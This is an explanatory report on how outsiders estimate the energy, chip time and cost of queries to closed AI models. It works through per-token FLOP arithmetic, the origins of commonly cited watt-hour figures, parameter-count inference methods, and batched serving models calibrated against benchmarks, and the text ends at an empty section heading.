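# Estimating the Inference Compute of Closed AI Models from Outside the Lab

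## What is estimated, and what outsiders can see

A closed AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is one that a company runs on its own or rented computers and lets people use without releasing the model itself. Developers of these models rarely publish how much computation, electricity or money one answer takes, so outside researchers estimate it from the length and speed of answers, price lists, chip specifications, financial filings, and measurements on open models, whose files anyone can download and run. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues note in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) that published figures for the electricity used by a single query differ by more than a factor of ten. Some of that spread is real disagreement about models and chips, but a good deal of it arises because people use the same name for different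 measurements.

### The terms

*Inference* means running a trained model to produce answers. The model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a 400-word answer is a little over 500 tokens. Computation is measured in *FLOPs*, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a common chip in AI data centres, can perform at most 989 trillion FLOPs per second at 16-bit precision.

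A model's *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers set during training. A *mixture of experts* is a model that contains many sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters used to process a given token are the *active parameters*. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

A model answers in two stages. In *prefill*, it processes the whole input in parallel, for example all 8,000 tokens of a long document. In *decode*, it writes the output one token at a time. To avoid reprocessing the input for every new token, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a *key-value (KV) cache* and reads them back at each step. The chips also have to read the weights that the new token uses. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a May 2026 article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in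 AI, gives sizes for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The cache for an 8,000-token input takes up about 280 megabytes, and the full set of weights takes up 500 gigabytes.

Because generating each token requires so much reading, providers serve many requests at the same time, which is called *batching*. The number of simultaneous requests is the *batch size*. If DeepSeek-V3 is stored at one byte per parameter and serves one user, the chips read about 37 gigabytes of active weights to write one token. With 500 users, whose tokens together use nearly all the experts, the chips read up to 671 gigabytes but produce 500 tokens, which is about 1.3 gigabytes per token plus each user's own cache. *Utilisation* is the share of a chip's maximum FLOP/s that does useful work, so an H100 that performs 99 trillion useful operations a second is at 10%.

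A *watt-hour* (Wh) is 3,600 joules, which a 10-watt bulb uses in six minutes. *Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average PUE of 1.09 for Google's data centres, so cooling and power conversion add 9 Wh for every 100 Wh that the computers use.

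### From a query to its cost

Most estimates start with a query and convert it in turn to tokens, FLOP, chip-seconds, energy and cost. The arithmetic is easy to follow for an open model because its size is public. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 writes a 500-token answer to a short question.

Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A token therefore needs about 2 × 37 billion = 74 billion FLOP, and the answer needs 37 trillion. This leaves out the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones and adds little computation for short texts but a lot for long ones. An H100 at its maximum rate would finish in 0.037 seconds. No chip runs at its maximum rate in practice. Epoch AI assumed 10% utilisation in a February 2025 calculation for ChatGPT, which raises the figure to 0.37 chip-seconds. Epoch also allowed 1,500 watts for each H100, including its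 share of the server and the building, and assumed an average draw of 70% of that, or 1,050 watts. The answer then takes about 390 joules, or 0.11 Wh. At Epoch's rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, it costs about 0.02 cents.

In one line:

energy in Wh = (tokens × 2 × active parameters) ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation) × watts ÷ 3,600

Because the factors multiply, their errors multiply too. If the model is twice as large as supposed and utilisation is half as high, the true energy is four times the estimate. Oviedo and colleagues avoid the FLOP step by dividing a fully loaded server's power by its measured tokens per second, then multiplying by PUE. This removes the need to guess utilisation, but it requires throughput data for the specific model, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

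For a closed model most of the inputs to this arithmetic disappear from view, though not evenly.

| Link | Public | Observable by using the model | Known only to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query to tokens | Average words per token | Text in and out; token counts on the developer interface | Calls to supporting models; the mix of short and long queries across all users |
| Tokens to FLOP | The rule of two FLOP per active parameter; designs of open models | Nothing directly | Active parameters; attention design; shortcuts in decoding |
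| FLOP to chip-seconds | Chip specifications; benchmarks of open models | Delay before the first token; tokens per second | Which chips, how many, batch size, utilisation |
| Chip-seconds to energy | Rated power; company-wide PUE | Nothing | Actual power draw; idle machines; which site served the query |
| Chip-seconds and energy to cost | Chip rental rates; electricity tariffs | The bill, which shows the price | What the company pays for chips and power; its margin |

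Token counts are the easiest thing to get. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and even when the company hides that text, its API can report how many tokens it contained, as Epoch AI found with OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. But token counts miss some of the computation. Google's accounting for its Gemini app, for example, includes supporting models, hidden from users, that classify, score and route prompts.

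Outsiders can also measure a closed model's speed, but they can't work out chip time from speed alone, because they can't tell whether the speed comes from small batches, a small model or newer chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has published benchmarks of the Kimi models that show the effect of batch size. On Nvidia's GB200 system, each chip processed 8,980 tokens a second when each user received 64, and 733 when each user received 141. Speed per user roughly doubled while the work done per chip fell twelvefold, because the system was handling about 27 requests at a time instead of about 1,200. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning a GB200 chip at $1.86 an hour, so a million tokens cost about 6 cents at the slower speed and 70 cents at the faster one.

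### What "energy per query" leaves open

A figure in watt-hours per query is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a query. Oviedo and colleagues use the most common definition, one prompt and its answer. This works well for chats but poorly for agents, which are programs that plan, call tools and query the model repeatedly to carry out one instruction. In the International Energy Agency (IEA) figures that Ritchie summarises in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, an agentic query consists of four to six successive calls, and agentic and reasoning tasks take from several to tens of watt-hours. Real sessions can be much longer. In January 2026, Willison reported a heavy coding-agent user's estimate that a day's use equalled about 4,400 "typical queries". Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which estimates energy for closed models, therefore separates chat sessions from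 agentic ones. It also assumes the same number of tokens for every model, so its estimates don't reflect differences in how much models write.

The choice between median and mean also matters. If nine queries use 0.3 Wh each and a tenth uses 5 Wh, the median is 0.3 Wh and the mean is 0.77 Wh, but only the mean gives the total electricity used when multiplied by ten. Real workloads seem to be about this lopsided. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, simulated a mix of six tasks, from ordinary chat to deep problem solving, and got a median of 0.297 Wh and a mean of 0.797 Wh. The top tenth of requests used 58% of the electricity. They chose the mix as an illustration rather than measuring it, so the mean-to-median ratio of 2.7 would change with a different mix, but it is hard to think of a realistic one in which the long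 tasks don't pull the mean well above the median.

Google says it reports a median because a few extreme prompts would distort the mean, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe a typical prompt. But its median is unusual because it doesn't reflect differences between prompts to the same model. Elsworth and colleagues rank the models behind the app by their average energy per prompt, then report the average for the model that served the middle prompt.

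An estimate can use both the wrong unit and the wrong statistic. If an organisation multiplies a "typical" figure by the number of messages its staff typed, it uses a median where it needs a mean and omits the calls that agents made on their own. In Garland and Heneghan's model of an Australian university, these two errors together understate present-day electricity use by a factor of about 3.4.

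The *energy boundary* is the list of what an energy figure counts. Elsworth and colleagues show its effect most clearly, because they computed two figures for the same product in the same month. The wide boundary gives 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini text prompt: 0.14 for the AI chips, 0.06 for the host computers' processors and memory, 0.02 for idle machines held in reserve, and 0.02 for cooling and other overhead. The narrow method gives 0.10 Wh, but it counts only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, so part of the gap comes from which data centres were sampled. The chips' fleet-wide figure is 0.14 Wh, so the boundary alone accounts for a factor of 1.7.

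Even the wide version leaves out training, users' own devices and the networks outside the data centre. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an Epoch AI guide, gives 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. That figure includes a share of the energy spent on developing the model, so it measures something different from Google's 0.24 Wh. Benchmarks, by contrast, often count only the chips. Ritchie notes that chips can account for as little as half of a large facility's electricity, in which case the full figure is double the chip-only figure.

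### Bounds, estimates and prices

A *bound* is a limit that the true value can't pass if the stated assumptions hold. A *best estimate* is a judgement about where the value probably lies. Epoch AI calculated that a ChatGPT query would use 0.041 Wh if the model had 100 billion active parameters, generated 500 output tokens and ran on H100s at their maximum rate. That figure is close to a lower bound. Epoch's best estimate, which allowed for realistic utilisation and power draw, was about 0.3 Wh.

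Since no chip exceeds its maximum speed, the smaller number is a floor, but only for a model of that size, on that chip, at 16-bit precision and the full 1,500 watts. H100s do twice as many operations per second at 8 bits, which would halve the floor, and a smaller model would lower it further. The bound is still useful because anyone who believes the true figure is lower has to say which assumption is wrong.

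Oviedo and colleagues report a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large models, with an interquartile range of 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. Half of their simulated queries fall outside that range by definition, so 0.60 Wh is not the most a query could use. The range reflects both ordinary variation in answer length and uncertainty about power draw and PUE.

*Price* is what the customer pays and *cost* is what the provider spends. In a 2026 article, Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI serves its GPT models at a gross margin of about 50% and that Kimi K2.6 sells close to cost. GPT-5.5 was then priced at $30 per million output tokens, so a 50% margin would put the cost of serving them at about $15. At a 75% margin the cost would be $7.50, but outsiders would see the same price. In the DeepSeek example above, electricity at ordinary US prices would come to roughly a tenth of the chip rental, so a provider's spending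 is a much better guide to chip time than to energy use.

### Who wants the numbers

People who use chatbots mostly want to know whether they should worry about their electricity use, and an order-of-magnitude estimate is enough for that. Ostrovsky calculates that an average American household would have to send more than 400 messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use. Heavy agent users need a figure per session or per day instead.

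Climate accountants need annual totals, so they need mean values and a wide boundary. Emissions from the AI services an organisation buys fit most naturally under Scope 3, the part of an emissions inventory that covers indirect emissions elsewhere in the value chain. Suppliers often disclose little about these emissions. Garland and Heneghan point out that Microsoft's emissions dashboard for its office software did not cover the Copilot assistant. Their own model estimates 17.3 megawatt-hours a year for a 20,000-student university, with a range from 3.1 to 47.1. That estimate may be enough to show whether AI is among the larger items in an inventory, but it is too imprecise to show whether use rose by a fifth since last year.

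The energy use of a typical chat query is almost irrelevant to grid planners. Ritchie, following the IEA, calculates that ten billion text queries a day, at a generous 1 Wh each, would make up about 2% of the electricity AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Planners need to know how much power a particular site will draw and when. They also need to know how fast heavier uses such as reasoning, video and agentic tasks are growing. These can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which also calls for more systematic disclosure from technology companies.

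Economists care more about chip time than electricity. They want to know what a token costs to produce and how many tokens the world's chips could produce. Epoch AI estimated that capacity at between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second for a Kimi-sized model on Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025. Regulators who write rules in terms of computation need an estimate in FLOP or chip-hours, and they need to know how wrong it might be before they hold a company to it.

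## Calculations from model size and chip specifications

Outsiders can estimate the energy a model uses per answer from the number of active parameters, which may itself be a guess, and the chip's data sheet. Epoch AI did this in February 2025 for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times since, so the estimate is out of date, but the method still applies to newer models.

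### The GPT-4o calculation

| Step | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per token | 2 FLOP × 100 billion active parameters | 200 billion FLOP |
| Computation per answer | × 500 output tokens | 100 trillion FLOP (1e14) |
| Chip time at the maximum rate | ÷ 989 trillion FLOP/s (9.89e14) | 0.1 H100-seconds |
| Chip time at 10% utilisation | ÷ 0.1 | 1 H100-second |
| Average power per chip | 1,500 W × 70% | 1,050 W |
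| Energy | 1 second × 1,050 W ÷ 3,600 | 0.3 Wh |

The 100 billion active parameters in the first row is a guess based on another guess. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters in total, give or take a factor of two. It took the top of that range, 400 billion, and assumed that GPT-4o was a mixture of experts that used a quarter of its parameters for each token. That fraction varies widely among open models. Mistral's Mixtral models have about 3.6 total parameters for every active one, and DeepSeek-V3 has 18.

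The 500 tokens are a deliberately high estimate, since replies in a large collection of chatbot conversations averaged a little over 260. The power figure starts from a standard server with eight H100s, which can draw 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. The building adds 10 to 20%. The 70% is based on a Microsoft team's finding that chips running language models typically drew 60 to 80% of their rated power, although Epoch applied it to the whole server and building.

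The 10% utilisation figure is the roughest hardware input. Training runs often reach 30 to 50%, but utilisation is lower during inference because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The prices that hosting companies charge for open models also suggest a figure near 10%.

Epoch tried to err on the high side throughout, and thought that other reasonable assumptions could give anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later corroborated the estimate. This lends some support to the final number but very little to the inputs, because a model half the size running at half the utilisation would also come out at 0.3 Wh.

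### How the answer depends on the inputs

The energy estimate rises in proportion to tokens, active parameters and power, and falls as the chip's maximum rate or utilisation increases. With 265 output tokens instead of 500, the GPT-4o figure falls to 0.16 Wh. If GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters and used all of them for every token, the figure would double to 0.6 Wh. If it instead activated the same share of those parameters as DeepSeek-V3 does, 11 billion would be active and the figure would be 0.03 Wh.

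The estimate depends only on the product of the chip's maximum rate and its utilisation, which here is about 99 trillion useful FLOP per second. Suppose a new chip has twice the H100's maximum rate but the same memory speed. If the H100 spent most of its time waiting for data from memory, the new chip will do little more useful work, and its utilisation will drop towards 5%. Applying the 10% figure to a newer chip therefore requires a new assumption about that chip.

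At 100% utilisation, the calculation gives Epoch's lower bound of 0.041 Wh. It leaves out attention and processing the input, but both would only add work, so the bound still holds. It also holds with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Every accepted token has still passed through the large model, so the technique raises utilisation without reducing the large model's FLOP per token.

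The lower bound on energy falls as models get smaller, so someone who doesn't know a model's size can't use it to dismiss a claim of low energy use. There is also no upper bound, because a provider that serves few users at a time can run its chips at well under 10% utilization.

### The 3 Wh figure

Before 2025, the usual figure for the energy used by a ChatGPT query was about 3 Wh. It comes from *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023), a commentary in *Joule* that reached the number in two ways.

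The first was a comparison with web search. Alphabet's chairman had said that an exchange with a language model would probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search, and Google had said in 2009 that a search used 0.3 Wh, which together give 3 Wh per exchange. But the chairman meant financial cost, most of which is for chips rather than electricity, and the search figure was 14 years old.

The second way starts from *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), which estimated that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers to produce 195 million responses a day. Each server held eight A100s, the chip that preceded the H100. De Vries assumed that every server drew 6.5 kilowatts around the clock, which comes to 564 megawatt-hours a day, or "at most" 2.9 Wh per response.

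Patel and Ahmad assumed a model with 175 billion parameters, all of them active, and responses of 2,000 tokens. Putting those two numbers into Epoch AI's calculation multiplies the result by 1.75 and by 4, raising it from 0.3 to 2.1 Wh. Several other differences affect the remaining factor of about 1.4, some increasing it and others reducing it. The A100 is slower than the H100, and Patel and Ahmad assumed that the hardware sat idle half the time, both of which increase it. They also gave a "sequence length of 4k", which Epoch AI reads as 4,000 input tokens, although it could mean input and output together. Their assumption of efficient 8-bit software reduces the factor, as does de Vries's figure of 6.5 kilowatts. That works out at 812 watts per chip, less than Epoch's 1,050, because it excludes the building's power use.

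The biggest reason for the tenfold gap is the assumed length of the answer. Two thousand tokens is about 1,500 words, and few chatbot answers are that long. In a follow-up article, SemiAnalysis counted about 350 tokens per answer in 84 real answers from Bing's chatbot, including tokens that users didn't see. If energy scales with length, de Vries's figure for a 350-token answer on the same 2023 hardware would be about 0.5 Wh. The fall from 3 to 0.3 Wh is so largely explained by length that it is poor evidence that ChatGPT became ten times more efficient in two years.

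De Vries also gives 8.9 Wh per request for a version of Google search with a chatbot built into every query, which seems to be a mistake. De Vries divided the daily electricity use of 512,821 servers by 9 billion searches a day, but Patel and Ahmad had calculated that number of servers for 320,000 searches a second, or 27.6 billion a day. Dividing by 27.6 billion gives 2.9 Wh again.

### Long inputs

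Processing a long document can take far more energy than writing the answer, although processing a short typed question takes almost none. Epoch AI estimated that a query uses about 2.5 Wh with a 10,000-token input, the length of a long magazine article, and almost 40 Wh with a 100,000-token input, or roughly 200 pages. Both figures include a 500-token answer.

Processing the input uses energy in two ways. Every token passes through the active weights, which uses energy in proportion to the input's length. The model also computes attention, and the energy for this roughly quadruples when the length doubles. Fitting these two terms to Epoch's figures suggests that attention uses about 0.2 Wh at 10,000 tokens, compared with 2 Wh for the weights, and that each uses about 20 Wh at 100,000 tokens.

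The long-input estimates can't be using the 10% utilisation from the main calculation. At that rate, passing 10,000 tokens through 100 billion parameters would take 5.9 Wh before counting attention. Epoch's result implies utilisation of about 30%, or a little over 40% if the chips draw full power. That is plausible for prefill, where chips process many tokens in parallel and wait less for memory, but the long-input estimates therefore depend on a separate assumption about utilisation.

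*Prompt caching* avoids much of this computation. The provider stores the KV cache from the first reading and reuses it for follow-up questions or other requests that begin with the same text. Ten questions about one 10,000-token document then take roughly 5 Wh in total, instead of 25 Wh if the document is reread each time. The real saving is slightly smaller because every new token still has to attend to the stored document. Providers pass on some of the saving through lower prices for cached tokens. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, a July 2026 news article, lists Kimi K3's prices as $3.00 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones.

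Better attention methods reduce only the part of the energy use that grows with the square of the length. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses *linear attention* in 69 of its 93 layers, according to *Kimi K3*, the description published with the model. These layers keep a memory of fixed size and update it with each token, instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. If GPT-4o had the same mix of layers, attention over 100,000 tokens would take about 5 Wh instead of 20. The whole query would take about 25 Wh instead of 40, because the 20 Wh for the weights would not change.

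By early 2025, Google offered models that accepted inputs of one to two million tokens. With ordinary attention, a request that long would take thousands of watt-hours, so Epoch AI concluded that Google had almost certainly found a more efficient method. Epoch AI didn't know whether OpenAI had done the same, so the 40 Wh figure is more a pessimistic case than a best estimate.

### Where the parameter counts come from

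OpenAI never published a parameter count for GPT-4o. Erdil (2024) inferred the 200 billion figure from the model's speed and price in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens. The older GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens a second at most and cost $30. Erdil compared these numbers with an internal Epoch model of how fast and cheaply chips could serve scaled-down versions of GPT-4, and judged that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size.

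Erdil warned that this "could easily be off by a factor of 2". I'd be inclined to widen that. 

The calculation starts from an unofficial figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, and OpenAI's markup over its costs was also unknown.

Guesses like this also come to seem more reliable as people repeat them. Thompson, who compiles a table of model sizes, cites Erdil's figure of 200 billion parameters as an outside check on an estimate for OpenAI's o1, but the sentence Thompson quotes is about GPT-4o. Thompson does state the margin of error, explaining that an entry of "2T" means roughly 1 to 3 trillion parameters, and perhaps 4.

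A newer approach estimates a model's size from what it has memorised, which avoids assumptions about prices and hardware. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked each model up to 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. A model can't deduce when a minor museum was founded, so it must have stored the date in its weights to answer correctly. Across 93 open models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Applying the same relationship to closed models gives estimates of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5, both from 2026.

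Li's 90% intervals around those estimates are very wide, running from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion for Claude Fable 5. Only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than a trillion parameters. Refusals also distort the scores. The estimate is 892 billion for Claude Opus 4.5 but 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8, which Li says is because the newer model declines more questions, not because it is smaller.

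Li's scores also fit poorly with Erdil's reasoning. GPT-4 scored 68.6% and GPT-4o 65.4%, which correspond to about 620 and 390 billion parameters on Li's line. That would make GPT-4o more than half the size of GPT-4, whereas Erdil estimated an eighth. The errors are large enough that both estimates could be roughly right, but in that case neither gives a precise size for GPT-4o.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates only lower bounds on parameter counts. The test measures how often a model correctly predicts the next word in 37 widely circulated texts, then compares the results with those of 19 open models that use all their parameters for every token. It puts GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 at 111 billion parameters or more, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 433 billion or more. When Nikolić tried the method on 16 open mixture-of-experts models,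 every bound was correct, but the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, got the same 111 billion bound as GPT-5.4.

For the newest models, rumours are often the only source for model size. Wallstreetcn's 2026 article *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* puts GPT-6 Astra at 10 trillion parameters, based on leaks posted on X.

The energy calculation requires the number of active parameters, so even a correct total is not enough. Memory tests don't help much in estimating the active count, because models appear to store facts across all their experts. Among the open mixture-of-experts models that Li tested, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, and active parameters explained 41%.

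### The same calculation for models of 2026

Kimi K3 is a useful test because Moonshot AI has published both its total parameter count, 2.8 trillion, and its active parameter count, 104 billion. Before the active count came out, outsiders knew the total and the number of experts, and *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated 50 billion active parameters. Multiplying the total by the share of experts used for each token, 16 out of 896, gives the same figure. The true count is about twice as high, presumably because some parts of the model, such as the attention layers and the shared experts, run for every token.

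With 104 billion active parameters and Epoch's other assumptions, a 500-token answer from Kimi K3 takes 0.31 Wh. This is almost the same as the GPT-4o figure, although Kimi K3 has seven times the total parameters that Epoch assumed for GPT-4o. In July 2026, Ostrovsky also gave a figure of around 100 trillion calculations per response for free chatbots.

But Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, so 500 tokens is probably too few. When Epoch AI asked several models five questions in early 2025, GPT-4o wrote 540 tokens on average and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini wrote nearly 1,400. At 1,400 tokens, Kimi K3 would use about 0.9 Wh.

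The uncertainty is far greater for closed models. Li's range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. The low end means 56 billion active parameters if the model has 27 parameters for every active one, as Kimi K3 does, and the high end means 3.8 trillion if it has four, as Epoch assumed for GPT-4o. Across that range, a 500-token answer would take 0.16 to 11 Wh on Epoch's H100 assumptions. Even Li's central figure of 4.7 trillion parameters gives 0.5 Wh with the first ratio and 3.5 Wh with the second.

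The total parameter count also has an effect on the hardware that this calculation leaves out. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than twice what a server with eight H100s can hold, so a provider has to spread the model over many chips. How much useful work those chips do depends on how quickly they can read the weights and how many users share each reading, and assuming a fixed 10% utilisation ignores both.

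## Models of how chips serve many users at once

During decoding, chips usually spend more time waiting for data than doing arithmetic. An H100 can perform about 300 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. But when it generates a token for a single user, it performs only two operations with each two-byte weight, or one per byte. It therefore runs at about 0.3% of its maximum rate, so dividing a FLOP count by the maximum rate would underestimate the chip time by a factor of about 300.

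Serving more users at once raises utilisation because the chip reads each weight once for the whole batch. With 30 users the same chip reaches 10% utilisation, the figure Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o, and with 300 users reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, derives this balance point for the simplest case, a model that runs on one chip, uses all its parameters for every token and handles short texts. Beyond that point, extra users slow everyone's answers without making tokens cheaper.

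A mixture of experts needs a larger batch to reach the balance point, because the chips read nearly all the weights while each token uses only a few of them. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, told Dwarkesh in *Reiner Pope* that a rule of thumb for this batch size is 300 times the ratio of total to active weights. Pope used a ratio of 8 for DeepSeek's model, which gives 2,400 users. The ratio from DeepSeek-V3's published parameter counts is 18, which gives about 5,400 users.

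### The larger of two times

Epoch AI turned this reasoning into a full serving model in May 2026. In this model, each stage takes as long as the slower of two jobs, doing the arithmetic or moving the data. Using the longer time rather than the sum is reasonable because chips can load the next layer's weights while they compute the current layer.

| Stage | Compute time | Data-movement time |
|---|---|---|
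| Prefill, whole input | users × input tokens × FLOP per token ÷ FLOP/s | (bytes of weights + users × bytes of cache written) ÷ bandwidth |
| Decode, one token per user | users × FLOP per token ÷ FLOP/s | (bytes of weights + users × bytes of cache read) ÷ bandwidth |

FLOP per token here includes attention, and bandwidth is the rate at which the chips read and write their memory. The two rows differ mainly in how many tokens the system processes each time it reads the weights, which is thousands of input tokens per user in prefill but only one token per user in decode.

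### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

Epoch AI applied the rule to Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, running on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips. The rack can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and read 576 terabytes a second from memory. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

The weights take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each, so the rack needs 0.87 milliseconds to read them once and 868 milliseconds to read them 1,000 times for a 1,000-token answer. All users share that time. The rack also has to read each user's own cache, which averages about 280 megabytes, for every token. Over 1,000 tokens, this adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user.

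Arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per user for the input. For the output, Epoch's article gives 0.3 milliseconds in one place and 0.5 in another. The table uses 0.5, as Epoch's final formula does, and assumes that the rack can overlap all reading with all arithmetic.

| Users at once | Moving data | Computing | Output tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 0.15 s | 109,000 |
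| 400 | 1.07 s | 0.60 s | 374,000 |
| 870 | 1.30 s | 1.31 s | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 1.87 s | 3.00 s | 667,000 |

Up to about 870 users, bandwidth is the limit, and each extra user adds very little time to each batch. Going from 100 to 400 users more than triples the rack's output but increases the time per batch by only a sixth. Above 870 users, computing is the limit and total output stops growing. With the lower figure of 0.3 milliseconds, computing would become the limit at about 1,090 users.

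Decoding alone would never reach that switch in this example, because each additional user adds at least as much reading as arithmetic. The switch happens only because the same rack also handles prefill, which adds a lot of arithmetic and almost no reading. Longer inputs therefore make it happen with fewer users, only 130 at 25,000 input tokens, because the attention work for an input grows with the square of its length.

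### Chunked prefill and speculative decoding

The overlap in the table depends on *chunked prefill*. The rack's arithmetic units are partly idle while it decodes answers for one batch, so the provider cuts the next batch's inputs into pieces and uses the idle capacity to process them. Serving 870 users would otherwise take 0.87 seconds of prefill followed by 1.30 seconds of decoding. Chunked prefill fits both into about 1.3 seconds, so the rack produces two-thirds more tokens per second. The real gain is smaller, especially for long inputs, because the attention calculations for the two stages have to run separately.

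Some providers put prefill and decode on separate groups of chips instead. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do this because new inputs keep interrupting decoding when the two stages share chips. The total work is about the same, but throughput then depends on how well the provider divides its chips between the two groups, and outsiders can't see that division.

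In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, keeping those before the first rejection. This produces more tokens each time the large model's weights are read. If the large model accepts each token with probability *a* and the small model drafts *n* at a time, Erdil gives the average yield per pass as (1 − *aⁿ*) ÷ (1 − *a*). With 80% acceptance and four drafted tokens, that comes to 2.95. Acceptance rates for pairs of Meta's open Llama models were mostly between 70% and 90%.

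That yield is close to the threefold gain in decoding throughput that Epoch AI assumes for a fixed number of users. Speculative decoding doesn't speed up prefill, so the gain for a whole request is 1.6 to 2 times. The gain disappears once computing becomes the limit, because the rack then has no spare arithmetic capacity for checking draft tokens. In the Kimi example, dividing the decode reading time by three would make computing the limit at about 220 users instead of 870, ignoring the work wasted on rejected drafts. The rack's maximum output would stay the same, but the rack could reach it with far fewer users and serve each of them faster.

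Speculative decoding may help mixture-of-experts models less, because draft tokens can be routed to different experts, so the chips have to read more weights. The savings can still be large. Patel and colleagues report that the cost of one DeepSeek-R1 setup fell from 25 cents to under 6 cents per million tokens when they turned on multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding built into the model.

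NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark* shows how much these choices matter together. It replayed coding-agent sessions with about 200,000 tokens of context on 24 GB200 chips. A plain setup handled about 1,700 tokens per second per chip. Adding speculative decoding raised this to about 4,000. Using separate chips for prefill and decode, with better handling of stored caches, raised it to about 5,400. Software doesn't account for the whole threefold gain, because the number of simultaneous requests also rose from 8 to 32. But the model and the chips, which outsiders usually try hardest to identify, stayed the same throughout.

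### Checking the model against benchmarks

The unadjusted formulas overestimate speed. With 870 users, they predict that each user receives 1,000 tokens in 1.3 seconds, or almost 770 tokens a second, while the commercial services that Epoch AI checked ran at roughly 30 to 60 tokens a second. The formulas leave out communication between chips, scheduling delays and inefficient software.

Epoch therefore added three correction factors and fitted them to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design as K2.6. The runs came from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' public collection of speed tests. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their maximum FLOP/s and 30% of their maximum bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. That delay alone limits each user to 200 tokens a second, unless speculative decoding produces several tokens per pass. The two efficiencies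 slow memory reads more than arithmetic, so in the formulas above they raise the number of users at which computing becomes the bottleneck from about 870 to about 4,500.

The calibration lowers the estimate for a full rack to about 400,000 output tokens a second. The article gives the uncalibrated figure as both 610,000 and 640,000 without explaining the difference, which is small compared with the other errors. Before calibration, the model overestimated the benchmark runs by a factor of five on average, but the correction for a full rack is only a factor of about 1.6. Epoch attributes this to the model being less biased at high throughput, but the largest runs Epoch used were much smaller than a full rack. The 400,000 figure is therefore an extrapolation, and Epoch's estimate of the world's token capacity depends on it.

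Other measurements suggest that Epoch's figure is too high. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, the best run processed 12,587 tokens per second per chip. Input tokens outnumbered output tokens eight to one, so each chip produced about 1,400 output tokens per second, or 100,000 for a rack of 72. That is a quarter of Epoch's figure. The run didn't use speculative decoding, but even if that doubled the output, the rack would produce only half of what the calibrated model predicts.

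Finn makes a similar comparison in *Inference Arithmetic* for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and finds that real systems reach 20 to 50% of the throughput such formulas predict. Finn's company sells inference, but reporting such a wide gap does not obviously benefit its product. For rough estimates, dividing a purely theoretical throughput by two to five seems safer than dividing by Epoch's 1.6.

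### Energy and chip cost per million tokens

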